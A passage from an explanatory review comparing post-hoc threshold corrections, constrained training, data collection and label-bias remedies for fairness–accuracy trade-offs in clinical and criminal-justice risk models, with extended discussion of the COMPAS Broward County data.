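The threshold tool lost 17 times as much accuracy as constrained training for almost the same parity, probably because it was optimizing something other than the share of correct decisions, as in the experiments of Tomar and Narla. It predicted long stays much more often in both groups, and false positive rates rose from 12% for White patients and 27% for Black patients to roughly 38% for both. Thresholds had higher balanced accuracy, at about 62% compared with 60% for constrained training. These results therefore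 do not contradict Cruz and Hardt, who found that thresholds do at least as well when researchers compare like with like.

Constrained training kept its accuracy by levelling down, which means it identified fewer patients in the group with the higher rate. It identified only a third of the Black patients who would stay, down from just over half, while the rate for White patients rose slightly. The results by age were similar, with the rate among patients over 55 who stayed falling from 67% under the original model to 31%, and the rate for those under 25 rising from 22% to 30%. Adjusting the thresholds raised the youngest group's rate to 65% and left the oldest group's almost unchanged, but overall accuracy fell by more than 4 points.

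The constrained method also makes some decisions by chance, because it trains a series of models and then chooses among them at random. Anyone who rejects post-hoc correction because it randomizes predictions would have to reject this training method too.

The threshold tool failed on one of the four models, a neural network. For long stays, it lowered accuracy by almost 3 points and widened the gap between Black and White patients from 21 points to 23. The researchers suggest that the network's scores clustered near 0 and 1, so moving a threshold changed few predictions. That explanation is doubtful, because the method of Hardt and colleagues can randomize decisions when no fixed threshold is precise enough, and the researchers had about 51,000 records to tune it on. A fault in how they applied the tool seems at least as likely.

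The paper gives no calibration figures, so a clinic can't tell whether the original gaps came from misleading scores or from real differences in risk. The gaps also changed over time, which means a clinic would have to update its thresholds along with its model. When the researchers repeated the analysis on records from 2020 to 2023, the dropout model's error-rate gap by race was 15 points instead of 27.

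### A limit on lost accuracy

A hospital can decide in advance how much accuracy it is willing to lose. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, built such a limit into a procedure for auditing clinical models. They tested it on simulated patients, running each of 16 conditions three times with 12,000 patients per run. The results show how the method behaves when its designers know the ground truth, but not how large the fairness gaps or accuracy losses would be in a real hospital.

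Roy and colleagues made two post-hoc changes for groups defined by insurance type. They first recalibrated each group's scores separately. Then they searched for the group-specific thresholds that most narrowed the gap in error rates while keeping at least 96% of the original overall accuracy.

| Average over 48 runs | Original model | Recalibrated | Recalibrated, with new thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
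| Largest gap in error rates (points) | 51 | 52 | 22 |
| Average calibration error (points) | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Runs in which the gap narrowed | | 19 | 48 |

Recalibration makes a given score mean the same risk in every group. This kind of repair raised net benefit in the ward described earlier. Here it improved calibration in 33 of the 48 runs but did not narrow the average gap. Miscalibration therefore seems to have caused little of the gap, and the new thresholds probably narrowed it by making decisions follow true risk less closely.

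The limit is stricter than the 10% that Mackin and colleagues allowed in New York. If a model is right about 80% of patients, the limit lets its accuracy fall to 76.8%. Under this limit the gap shrank by more than half but remained large. Part of the remaining gap may be there because the search does not always find the best thresholds. The limit applies only to the patients used to choose the thresholds, so accuracy could fall further among new patients.

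A limit on the loss of overall accuracy does not protect small groups. Under a limit of 3.2 points, a group that makes up a tenth of the patients could lose 32 points, as long as nobody else lost any. In the opioid data, accuracy fell by 0.2 points overall but by almost 3 points for Black patients. Roy and colleagues cite a 2021 study of chest X-rays in which classifiers most often missed disease in patients who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group, even when the overall AUROC was above 0.90. A hospital could instead limit the loss for each group separately.

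Such a limit also treats every error as equally serious. Roy and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on how a hospital uses the score. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they would prioritize equal rates of missed cases while holding the number of alarms fixed. They cite an estimate that each hour of delay in effective treatment lowers survival in septic shock by about 7.6%. Too many alarms are also dangerous, because staff begin to ignore them. For readmissions, they would also equalize rates of missed cases but tolerate more false alarms, because coordinators have days to respond.

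They choose calibration for predictions of death in hospital because doctors use these scores as probabilities when they talk to families about whether to continue aggressive treatment. If a model overstates the risk for one group, doctors may talk to those patients' families too early about limiting care. Changing the thresholds would not correct this, because doctors and families discuss the predicted probability itself.

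A model's average calibration error can be much smaller than its error at the scores that matter for a decision. Roy and colleagues divided the scores into ten ranges and found an average error of about 7 points, but an error of 34 points in the worst range. Some of the 34-point error is probably noise, since half of the groups had about 300 test patients or fewer across all ten ranges. For a guideline such as the one for statins, a hospital would need to check calibration near scores of 7.5% and 20%, with enough patients from each group near those scores.

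Error rates are also hard to measure in small groups. In the simulated data, the smallest racial group had on average only nine test patients with the disease, so one more missed case would lower its true positive rate by 11 percentage points. Roy and colleagues tested 15 characteristics, and for 12 of them the observed gap was too small to detect reliably with their data. A hospital that set thresholds from so few cases might be correcting a gap that did not exist.

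A real gap can still change after a hospital has corrected for it. Roy and colleagues simulated a model that began to miss more cases among patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. At a middle setting, their monitoring system detected the change in 40 of 48 runs, after an average of about 3,000 more patients, and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of the three simulated populations, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. An alarm tuned at one hospital could therefore be unreliable at another.

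## What studies of court records show

Most estimates of what a court would lose by requiring parity use data from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of everyone the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, matched them to later arrests, and published its analysis in 2016. Researchers have reused the records ever since, partly because they can use them to measure a correction's effects in violent crimes and needless detentions.

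### Two descriptions of the same errors

In the ProPublica article *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that COMPAS was biased against Black people. The figures behind the article are in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated anyone who scored 5 or above (medium or high risk) as flagged. It defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates.

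| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of racial bias on how often COMPAS flagged defendants who did not reoffend and how often it missed those who did. COMPAS flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (45%) and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not (23%). Northpointe replied that the scores meant the same for both groups, and the data roughly support this. Of the 2,174 Black defendants COMPAS flagged, 37% did not reoffend, compared with 41% of the 854 white defendants it flagged.

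COMPAS's false positive rate was 1.9 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. By Chouldechova's formula, the difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.6 to this ratio. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which contributes another factor of 1.4, but its flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which reduces the ratio by 15%.

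The paper *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* notes that some critics objected to ProPublica's merging of the medium and high categories. But COMPAS's error rates are still unequal if only scores of 8 and above count as flags. The false positive rates are then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger ratio than with the merged categories. Northpointe's defence also holds up. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues found that among defendants with a score of 7, 61% of Black and 60% of white defendants reoffended.

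A high-risk score indicated a lower chance of reoffending for women than for men. Within two years, 47.5% of women rated high risk had reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### The price of parity in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used court records to estimate how much violent crime would rise if a court equalized its rates across racial groups. They studied 3,377 Black and white defendants whom COMPAS had scored within 30 days of an arrest. Each defendant was either arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent two years outside jail or prison without such an arrest.

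The researchers trained a new model on each defendant's age, sex, number of prior convictions and COMPAS violence score. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.73, and adding race did not improve it.

The researchers then imagined a court that detains 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. For each fairness standard, they looked for the thresholds that would prevent as much violent crime as possible. They trained the model and chose thresholds on a random 70% of the data, measured the results on the rest, and averaged them over 100 random splits.

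| Standard | Share of detainees who are low-risk | Rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The comparison is with a single threshold for everyone, and "low-risk" people are those whom that threshold would have released, though some may have been only just below it. The third standard compares defendants within four bands (no prior convictions, one or two, three or four, and five or more). The loss is smaller under this standard because it allows differences in detention that result from criminal records. If the researchers had controlled for every variable in the data, there would have been no loss, because the standard would no longer have constrained the court's decisions.

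The single threshold detains Black defendants at more than twice the rate of white defendants (40% compared with 18%). This is also true among people who would not go on to commit a violent offence (32% compared with 14%).

A 30% detention rate means about 1,010 detainees in a group of this size. Demographic parity would free roughly 175 Black defendants and detain about as many additional white defendants, so around 40% of the white detainees would be people whom the single threshold would have released.

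The number of additional crimes is harder to work out because it depends on how many people in the sample reoffended violently. In ProPublica's sample for violent crime, which also included other races, 16% did. At that rate, about 200 future violent offenders would be free under the single threshold, and a 9% rise would mean a little under 20 more over two years. That is about one for every nine pairs of defendants who change places. About two-thirds of the people detained under the single threshold would not have been arrested for a violent crime.

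### Limits of the Broward estimates

Much of the result depends on the fixed detention rate. Because the court must detain the same number of people, it has to detain a white defendant for every Black defendant it releases. If the rate could change, the court could reach demographic parity by lowering the Black detention rate to 18%. That would release about 420 more people without detaining any additional low-risk defendants, but violent crime would rise further. Alternatively, the court could raise the white rate to 40%, which would reduce violent crime by detaining about 320 more people, most of them probably harmless. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention less drastic options, such as a higher threshold for everyone or community supervision instead of jail.

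The main results have no margins of error. Averaging over 100 divisions of the data reduces the chance effects of any one division, but all of them use the same 3,377 people. If about a fifth of the defendants who change places would reoffend violently, the 9% estimate has a margin of about 7 percentage points either way from chance alone. The 4% estimate would have a margin of about 5 points and might not differ from zero. These rough margins leave out errors in the model itself. The single-threshold theorem implies that parity causes some loss if the scores are close to true risk, so the uncertainty is mainly about the size of the loss.

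The sample also overrepresents people arrested for violent crimes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) explains that the arrest records run only to the end of March 2016. Someone scored in September 2014 had been followed for less than two years by then, and so could enter the sample only through a violent arrest. Such cases raise the apparent rate of violent reoffending, which was 16% in this sample but 11% in a larger ProPublica table of 6,454 people from the same county. The sample also leaves out people who spent most of the period in jail, who may have been more dangerous than those who were free.

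ProPublica linked scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found mistakes in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. No one outside the county seems to know how it decided a defendant's race. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) asked one of ProPublica's reporters for their paper *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, but the reporter did not know. Police elsewhere may record race from a person's own description, other state records or an official's impression, and one person's recorded race can change from one record to the next. A court with separate thresholds for each race would base detention partly on the race recorded.

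The outcome measured is arrest, which may reflect policing as well as behaviour. The calculation gives equal weight to every detention and to every violent crime, although violent crimes range from aggravated assault to murder. It also assumes that detention prevents any violent offence for two years, when many people held before trial go home much sooner. If pretrial detention prevents fewer crimes than assumed, releasing high-risk defendants would add fewer violent crimes than estimated.

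In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues object more generally to researchers who use these records to demonstrate a method without considering how criminal justice works. This objection applies less to Corbett-Davies and colleagues than to most, because they measure crime and detention instead of a benchmark score. Their figures are still stronger evidence that parity can noticeably worsen these outcomes than evidence of how much it would worsen them in another court.

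### Newer estimates

The loss of accuracy depends on the fairness standard, even within the same data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) trained a model on ProPublica's records and looked for the most useful thresholds under two standards. Requiring positive decisions to be correct equally often in both groups changed the thresholds only slightly, because the two groups' risks were similarly distributed in the relevant range. Requiring the same of negative decisions led to very different thresholds. The best rule then released every white defendant with a risk score below 0.98, which would mean releasing nearly all of them.

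*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) also reaches demographic parity, but by adjusting the settings that control how a model learns until it flags Black and white people at similar rates. This lowered accuracy, and the fairer models seemed more likely to miss Black or Hispanic people at high risk of re-arrest, but they very rarely flagged low-risk people.

That finding looks very different from the 17% of low-risk detainees in Broward County. The quota may explain part of the difference, because a model that can flag fewer people overall can reach parity by missing more high-risk people in one group, without flagging low-risk people in the other. "Low-risk" may also mean something different in the two studies, since Corbett-Davies and colleagues apply it to anyone below the single threshold. The newer result gives some reason to doubt that parity must put many harmless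 people in jail, but it does not remove the harm to public safety. It also gives little evidence about what group-specific thresholds would do to the same scores, because the method changes the model itself.

A court can lose less accuracy by accepting approximate parity. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) propose minimizing a weighted total of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small distance of each other. They argue that this makes a solution easier to find, can raise accuracy, and forces an agency to state how bad it considers each kind of error. The gain in accuracy is expected in theory, because closing the last part of a gap usually reduces accuracy the most. But limiting the gap in false negative rates, which measure how often the court misses future offenders, would not by itself narrow the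 gap in false positives that ProPublica made famous.

### Giving a model access to race

Federal records offer a much larger sample than Broward County's. In *Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2020) studied 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision after a conviction. They compared three ways of removing bias from a tool that predicts arrest for a violent crime: leaving race out, "blinding" the model to race's effects, and letting the model use race.

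All the resulting models ranked people about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72. But the correlation between score and race ranged from 0.00 to 0.21. The models also differed in the trade-off between equal false positive rates and flags that were equally reliable for both groups. Skeem and Lowenkamp conclude that including race in a model can give the best calibration and the smallest imbalance in error rates.

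Even with similar AUROCs, using the models might not prevent the same number of crimes at the threshold an agency uses. The researchers also matched the Black and white people in their sample, so the results may not carry over directly to everyone under supervision. Still, the study is a useful counterweight to the Broward figures because it suggests that agencies can change how a score relates to race without losing much ability to tell higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

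Letting a model use race is different from giving each race its own threshold. *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* illustrates this with two burglars, one Black and one white, who each have two convictions for drug possession and six points for everything else. Suppose police target Black people for drug arrests, so the model adds one point per drug conviction for Black defendants and two for white defendants. The tool then classifies the white burglar as high-risk with 10 points, but not the Black burglar, who has 8.

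In this example, the model gives a drug conviction a different weight in each group because the conviction means something different in each. A separate threshold would treat all Black defendants with a given score more leniently, whether or not they had drug convictions. If the different weights are right, they make the scores more accurate and can also narrow the gap in error rates. But adding race to the model did not improve its ranking of defendants in Broward County, so the benefit probably depends on the records available.

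### Doubts about correcting labels, and an alternative

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, criticize post-hoc corrections that switch some people's predictions at random. They expect overall accuracy to fall to about that of the group for which the model predicts worst. The more the groups' base rates differ, the more predictions the method has to switch, so it does the most damage where the original disparity is likely to be greatest. They add that the only consolation may be that everyone is equally worse off.

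This argument is based on how the method works, and Berk, Heidari and colleagues offer it as a general expectation, not a proved limit. It applies most strongly when the correction uses only yes-or-no predictions, since detailed scores reduce the loss. Berk, Heidari and colleagues also say it is unclear how best to account for one error being worse than another, although the linear program of Hardt and colleagues can give each error its own weight.

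They add that a tool with equal error rates can still treat groups unequally in other ways. In one of their invented examples, half of 1,000 women and two-thirds of 1,500 men fail on parole. The tool misses 40% of the failures and wrongly flags 40% of the successes in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. But there is one missed failure for every false alarm among women, and two among men. By that measure, a false alarm counts as much as a missed failure for women and twice as much for men. Predictions of failure are also wrong for 40% of the women flagged but only 25% of the men.

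Requiring equal treatment also doesn't determine which group's treatment should change. Berk, Heidari and colleagues want policymakers to make that choice openly and to see concrete figures, such as how many more armed robberies a tool would fail to predict if disparity were reduced by a given amount.

Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport*, took the treatment of white defendants as the standard. They used records of 300,000 people arraigned in a large American city. At arraignment, a magistrate reads the charges and decides on release. They trained a model only on white defendants to predict arrest for a violent crime within 21 months of release. They counted missing such a person as eight times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a risk threshold of about 11%.

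The model flagged 28% of white defendants, of whom only 15% were later arrested for a violent crime. It flagged 41% of Black defendants. The model was trained without any Black defendants' records, so this gap came from differences in the records themselves. For example, Black defendants were younger on average and had more prior arrests for violence. Overall, 7.5% of white defendants and 11% of Black defendants were later arrested for a violent crime.

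The researchers then changed the records of Black defendants before giving them to the model. They used optimal transport, a method that makes one group's distribution of characteristics match another's while changing the records as little as possible overall. In their example, an 18-year-old with three robbery arrests and a first arrest of any kind at age 14 might receive the record of a 20-year-old with one robbery arrest and a first arrest at 16. The method did not change the trained model or its forecasts for white defendants.

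Each final forecast was "violent arrest", "no violent arrest" or "either", with a 95% chance of including the true outcome. For white defendants, 3% of forecasts were "violent arrest", 58% were "no violent arrest" and 39% were "either". For Black defendants, the figures were 3%, 54% and 43% under the version of the method that a court could apply to new cases. The groups' forecasts were therefore close to demographic parity, though the result depends on what a magistrate does with the many people whose forecast is "either".

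Berk and colleagues argue that Black defendants can gain as a group while white defendants lose nothing. That holds for the forecasts, but they achieve it by giving up calibration. Black defendants had more recorded violent arrests, so giving both groups the same forecasts will tend to understate Black defendants' recorded risk. The researchers reply that recorded outcomes are a poor test, because nobody can observe how often police would have arrested the same Black defendants if police had treated them as white. They therefore don't claim to have equalized error rates or forecast accuracy. Their comparison of gains and losses also covers only defendants, not the people a released defendant might harm.

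## Repairing the data instead of the output

Berk and colleagues altered defendants' records to make the groups look alike. Chen and colleagues would rather developers find out why a model makes more errors for one group, and then collect data that would reduce those errors. They think trading accuracy for fairness makes sense only if a model is already close to Bayes optimal and no other measurable variable would help predict the outcome.

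### Noise, bias and variance

To explain a gap in errors, Chen and colleagues imagine training the same algorithm many times, each time on a different sample of records. A patient's main prediction is the one that most of the resulting models make. The error for each group then has three sources:

- Noise is the error that remains even with the Bayes optimal prediction, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes.
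- Bias is the error that arises when the main prediction differs from the Bayes optimal one.
- Variance is the error that arises when individual models differ from the main prediction because of the particular records in their samples.

The gap between two groups follows the formula that Zietlow and colleagues later applied to images. Grouped by source of error, it is

Gap = |(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|.

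The formula works for the share of wrong decisions, the false positive rate, the false negative rate and squared error. With squared error the three parts add up directly, but with yes-or-no predictions they need weights. If a patient has a 30% risk of dying, the best guess is survival, which is wrong 30% of the time. If 80% of the models predict survival and 20% predict death, they are wrong 38% of the time on average. Variance accounts for 20 of those points and noise for 18 rather than 30, because a model that departs from the best guess is sometimes right by luck.

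Each source of error calls for a different remedy.

| Source of the gap | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A blood test detects infection less reliably in group B, and nothing else in the record makes up for it | Measure new variables |
| Bias | Risk rises steadily with age in group A but is highest among the youngest and oldest in group B, and the model can only fit a straight line | Use a more flexible model |
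| Variance | The hospital has 20,000 records from group A and 200 from group B, so predictions for group B depend heavily on which 200 patients it has | Collect more records, especially from group B |

In these terms, a post-hoc correction usually adds bias to the predictions for one group, and a randomized correction adds something like variance. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap on average only if it uses new information or has more bias or variance than the Bayes optimal model. This follows because the gap is zero only when differences in bias and variance cancel the difference in noise, and the Bayes optimal model has no bias or variance.

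If the best possible predictor misclassifies 10% of group A and 20% of group B, a hospital with no new information can equalize the error rates only by misclassifying more of group A. If it cares about only one kind of error, such as missed infections, it could instead miss fewer in group B by treating more of that group's patients, but the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra infections found.

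Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a more general reason to prefer better data. They show that, when the outcome is yes-or-no and a model's scores are calibrated across the whole population, a weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and imbalance in errors between groups equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the outcome is distributed between the groups. If group A makes up 60% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected ones, that measure is 0.2. With a mean squared error of 0.15, the sum is 0.03. Correcting the output can reduce one kind of unfairness by increasing the other, whereas a new blood test that halved the mean squared error would halve the sum.

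The available inputs also affect whether a loss of accuracy can be worthwhile. *Algorithm Design* (2026), an economic analysis, proves that making predictions worse for both groups to increase fairness is justified only if the inputs are skewed towards one group. If they aren't, a regulator who bans group identity or another informative input gets a worse result than one who allows it.

### Income, intensive care and book reviews

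Chen and colleagues first tested their approach on census records of 32,561 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. They used a random forest and left sex out of its inputs. The model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men, and wrongly predicted high earnings for 3% of lower-earning women and 11% of lower-earning men.

Increasing the training sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. To estimate what still more data would do, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

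Error = α × n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the sample size and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. They estimated that gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 points in false positives would remain. The gap in false positives was already about 8 points, so more records of the same kind would apparently do nothing for it.

All three methods used to estimate noise gave higher estimates for men than for women. This difference could reflect unequal base rates rather than worse records for men. About 30% of the men and 10% of the women had high incomes, so a model that predicted low incomes for everyone would be wrong about three times as often for men.

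The researchers then looked for places where new variables might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. A finer classification of managerial jobs might therefore narrow the gap, but the researchers did not test one.

The second experiment used clinical notes from 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital. A simple model predicted whether each patient would die in the hospital, based on notes from their first 48 hours. The researchers sorted the notes by topic and found especially large differences in error among patients whose notes concerned cancer.

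| Ethnic group | Patients in the data | Died in the hospital | Error among cancer patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 832 | 10.3% | 12.3% |
| White | 18,377 | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| Asian | 583 | 14.2% | 21.6% |
| Black | 2,327 | 10.9% | 25.4% |
| Other | 3,761 | 18.4% | 30.2% |

Apart from Black patients, the groups with higher death rates had higher error rates. The death rates cover all patients, not just those with cancer, but they suggest that base rates explain part of the variation in errors. Base rates don't explain why the model's error rate was about twice as high for Black cancer patients as for Hispanic ones. The Hispanic figure must come from few people, since the data include only 832 Hispanic patients with any condition.

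The paper's supplement estimates that more records would not help the cancer patients, and recommends adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead. It also shows that confidence intervals for false positive and false negative rates mostly overlapped across the ethnic groups, with Asian patients the main exception. An equalized-odds correction might therefore have had little to correct in these data, even though overall error differed among the groups.

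Collecting data worked best in the third experiment, which had the lowest stakes. The task was to predict the ratings in 13,244 book reviews, only 18% of which were of books by women. Squared error was 0.36 for women's books and 0.22 for men's. When Chen and colleagues added only reviews of women's books, the error for women's books fell well below that for men's. Adding reviews of both kinds reduced both errors but left a gap. Adding more variables, the remedy they recommend for the cancer patients, had the same effect.

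Chen and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods "may unnecessarily sacrifice predictive accuracy when other solutions are available", but none of their experiments, including those in the supplement, used a post-hoc method. They inferred this from the benefits of extra data and from the theoretical work of Woodworth and colleagues. Testing it would require correcting the same models post hoc and comparing their accuracy with that of models trained on more data, at the same gap between groups. A hospital can also combine the two approaches by correcting its present model while it collects data for a better one.

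### Later evidence on adding data

More recent studies give mixed support to the idea that more data narrows gaps. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) removed some or all of a disadvantaged group's records from the training data and measured the gap in true positive rates. Even when it removed all of them, the gap grew by a statistically significant amount in only two cases, income data grouped by gender and the NIH dataset, in which the disadvantaged group had supplied almost half of the training records. In two other cases the gap shrank slightly.

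A model can perform well for a group with few records if its members resemble the majority. *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models* (2024) found no statistical correlation between an age group's share of the data and how well models performed for it. Patients aged 90 or over made up only 3% of the test data, yet the models performed better for them than for any other age group on every measure except accuracy. The paper suggests that their conditions and diagnoses were similar to those of patients aged 50 to 89, the majority.

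The source of training data can matter more than the amount. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) describes a hospital where accuracy differed by 33 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served groups. Adding records from three hospitals chosen for their suitability narrowed the difference to 5 points and raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 58% to 83%. Adding a plain mixture of other hospitals' records widened the difference to 41 points. These results come from one hospital selected as a case study, and the paper reports that the effects on groups are generally hard to predict.

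*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) tested several ways of adding intensive-care records to improve predictions for racial groups. Neither adding more patients from a group nor choosing records that resembled the existing ones reliably helped. Well-chosen data improved performance more than recalibrating the finished model, and doing both usually worked best. Recalibration doesn't aim to equalize error rates, so the study did not test parity corrections. Still, the results suggest that hospitals can combine better data with changes to the output.

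These results fit the decomposition, because extra records from the same source mainly reduce variance. Those records cannot close a gap caused by noise, and records from a different kind of hospital may introduce new errors.

### The costs of collecting data

Collecting new variables can also be unfair. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, analyse cases in which people with and without an outcome are harder to tell apart in a disadvantaged group, and work out when new variables would make this easier. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, objects to gathering these variables only from the disadvantaged group, because that group would bear the whole burden of making the model fair.

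Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, direct the same objection at Chen and colleagues, among others. They argue that data collection is often a form of surveillance, and that American authorities have watched some groups far more closely than others. Their examples include Black activists, Muslims since the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Answering the same question can also be riskier for some people than for others. A transgender person who discloses their gender identity, for instance, may face discrimination.

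This objection is stronger in courts than in hospitals. More information about family, work or drug use may give a court grounds to detain a defendant, while another blood test may get a patient better treatment. Cooper thinks extra collection might be more tolerable in healthcare than in mortgage lending. The recommendation for the cancer patients is also fairly mild, since hospitals often already hold laboratory results and medical histories. Cooper and Abrams don't rule out all new data, but they suggest limiting surveillance, perhaps by collecting a few very informative variables instead of many weak ones.

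Collecting data also takes time. A court that starts recording a new variable has to wait two years to find out how well it predicts reoffending within two years. For ten-year cardiovascular risk, a hospital would have to wait a decade. Cruz and Hardt's post-hoc corrections usually took seconds. If the current model is harming people, somebody has to decide how to use it while the data is being collected.

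Some noise will remain no matter what data people collect, because a future infection or crime may depend on events that have not happened yet. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers traditionally treat noise as irreducible, and bias and variance as reducible through better modelling. Chen and colleagues are more hopeful because they define noise relative to the variables already collected, so adding a new variable can reduce it.

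Developers may not be able to tell how much of a gap is noise. In the income data, one method estimated the noise for men at no more than 4% and another at no less than 10%, so at least one is wrong. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why a gap might exist than for estimating how much a hospital would gain by paying for new data.

### When the recorded outcome is the wrong target

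All of this assumes that the outcome label is right. A biased label can make both the gap and the loss of accuracy misleading.

The best-known medical case is a commercial algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting how much each patient would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because unequal access to care meant less money was spent on treating them. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

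That change would make the program less accurate at picking out expensive patients but more accurate at picking out sick ones. Collecting more cost records would not help, because the model would only get better at predicting cost, which is the wrong target.

Arrest data has the same problem in criminal justice. Cofone (2025), in a conference draft titled *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, cites a meta-analysis that found American police consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. Estimates of the difference vary widely, and some criminologists think Black suspects are on average more than twice as likely to be arrested. Bao and colleagues add that pretrial datasets can contain many other measurement errors. If arrest records understate white offending, some of the white defendants counted as a model's "false positives" did offend.

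Even adding variables can make a model less accurate when the label is biased. Imagine two neighbourhoods of equal size where 20% of residents offend, but police arrest 15% of residents in the first and 5% in the second. A model trained on arrests that ignores neighbourhood gives everyone a score of 10%, which is 10 points too low. A model that includes neighbourhood gives scores of 15% and 5%, which are 5 and 15 points too low. The second model predicts arrests better but offending worse, because the average squared gap between its scores and the true rate is a quarter larger. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler et al., 2024) shows that a new variable raises the true error if it increases the variance of the scores by more than twice what it adds to their covariance with the true outcome.

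Biased labels do less damage when a model cannot tell the groups apart. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) relabelled a random 25% of one group's diseased patients as healthy, trained classifiers on the result and tested them on correct labels. When group membership was hard to detect from the images, the classifiers mostly overcame the wrong labels, because they learned from the other group what disease looks like. The easier group membership was to detect, the more accuracy fell for the mislabelled group.

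### How parity can raise true accuracy

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness constraint can undo this kind of damage. For example, a hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients in group A and 500 in group B. In each group, half the patients test positive in a screening, and 80% of those who test positive have the disease, as do 20% of those who test negative. Doctors diagnose every case in group A but miss half of the cases in group B at random, and the hospital's records list the missed patients as healthy.

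According to the records, only 40% of group B patients who test positive have the disease. A model trained to minimize errors therefore flags group A patients who test positive and nobody in group B.

Suppose the developer requires equal opportunity during training. Flagging nobody in group B gives a true positive rate of zero, so the model would have to flag nobody in group A either, which would add many errors. Flagging everyone with a positive test gives a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. This holds even in the biased records, because the missed cases were a random half. This rule makes the fewest recorded errors of any that satisfy equal opportunity.

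| Rule | Accuracy according to the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flag positive tests in group A only | 78% | 70% |
| Flag positive tests in both groups | 75% | 80% |

Judged against the records, parity lowers accuracy by 3 points, but it actually raises accuracy by 10. Equalized odds would not have led to the same rule, because the rule's false positive rate in the records is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. Group B's rate is higher since many of its apparent false positives are real cases missing from the records. Blum and Stangl likewise find that equalized odds and demographic parity recover the best rule under narrower conditions than equal opportunity does.

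Blum and Stangl impose the constraint during training, but a post-hoc correction could produce the same rule here if the model outputs scores. In group B, patients who test positive would score 40% and the others 10%, so a 25% threshold for that group would separate them. A correction that had only the model's yes-or-no predictions could not separate them, because the model predicts no for everyone in group B.

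The theorem needs strong assumptions. The groups must have equal base rates, and the best rule must make errors equally often in both, with those errors spread evenly. Labels must not be too noisy, the advantaged group must be large enough, and the supply of data must be unlimited. The mislabelling must also be random among people with the outcome. If doctors mostly missed mild cases, or cases with negative tests, the recorded true positive rate would be wrong. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, but only if the most accurate rule is itself fair and robust.

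The assumption about base rates matters most. Suppose doctors had missed nobody, and only 40% of group B's positive-test patients and 10% of its other patients had the disease. The hospital's records would be identical, but enforcing equal opportunity would now reduce true accuracy from 78% to 75%. The hospital could not tell from its records which situation it was in.

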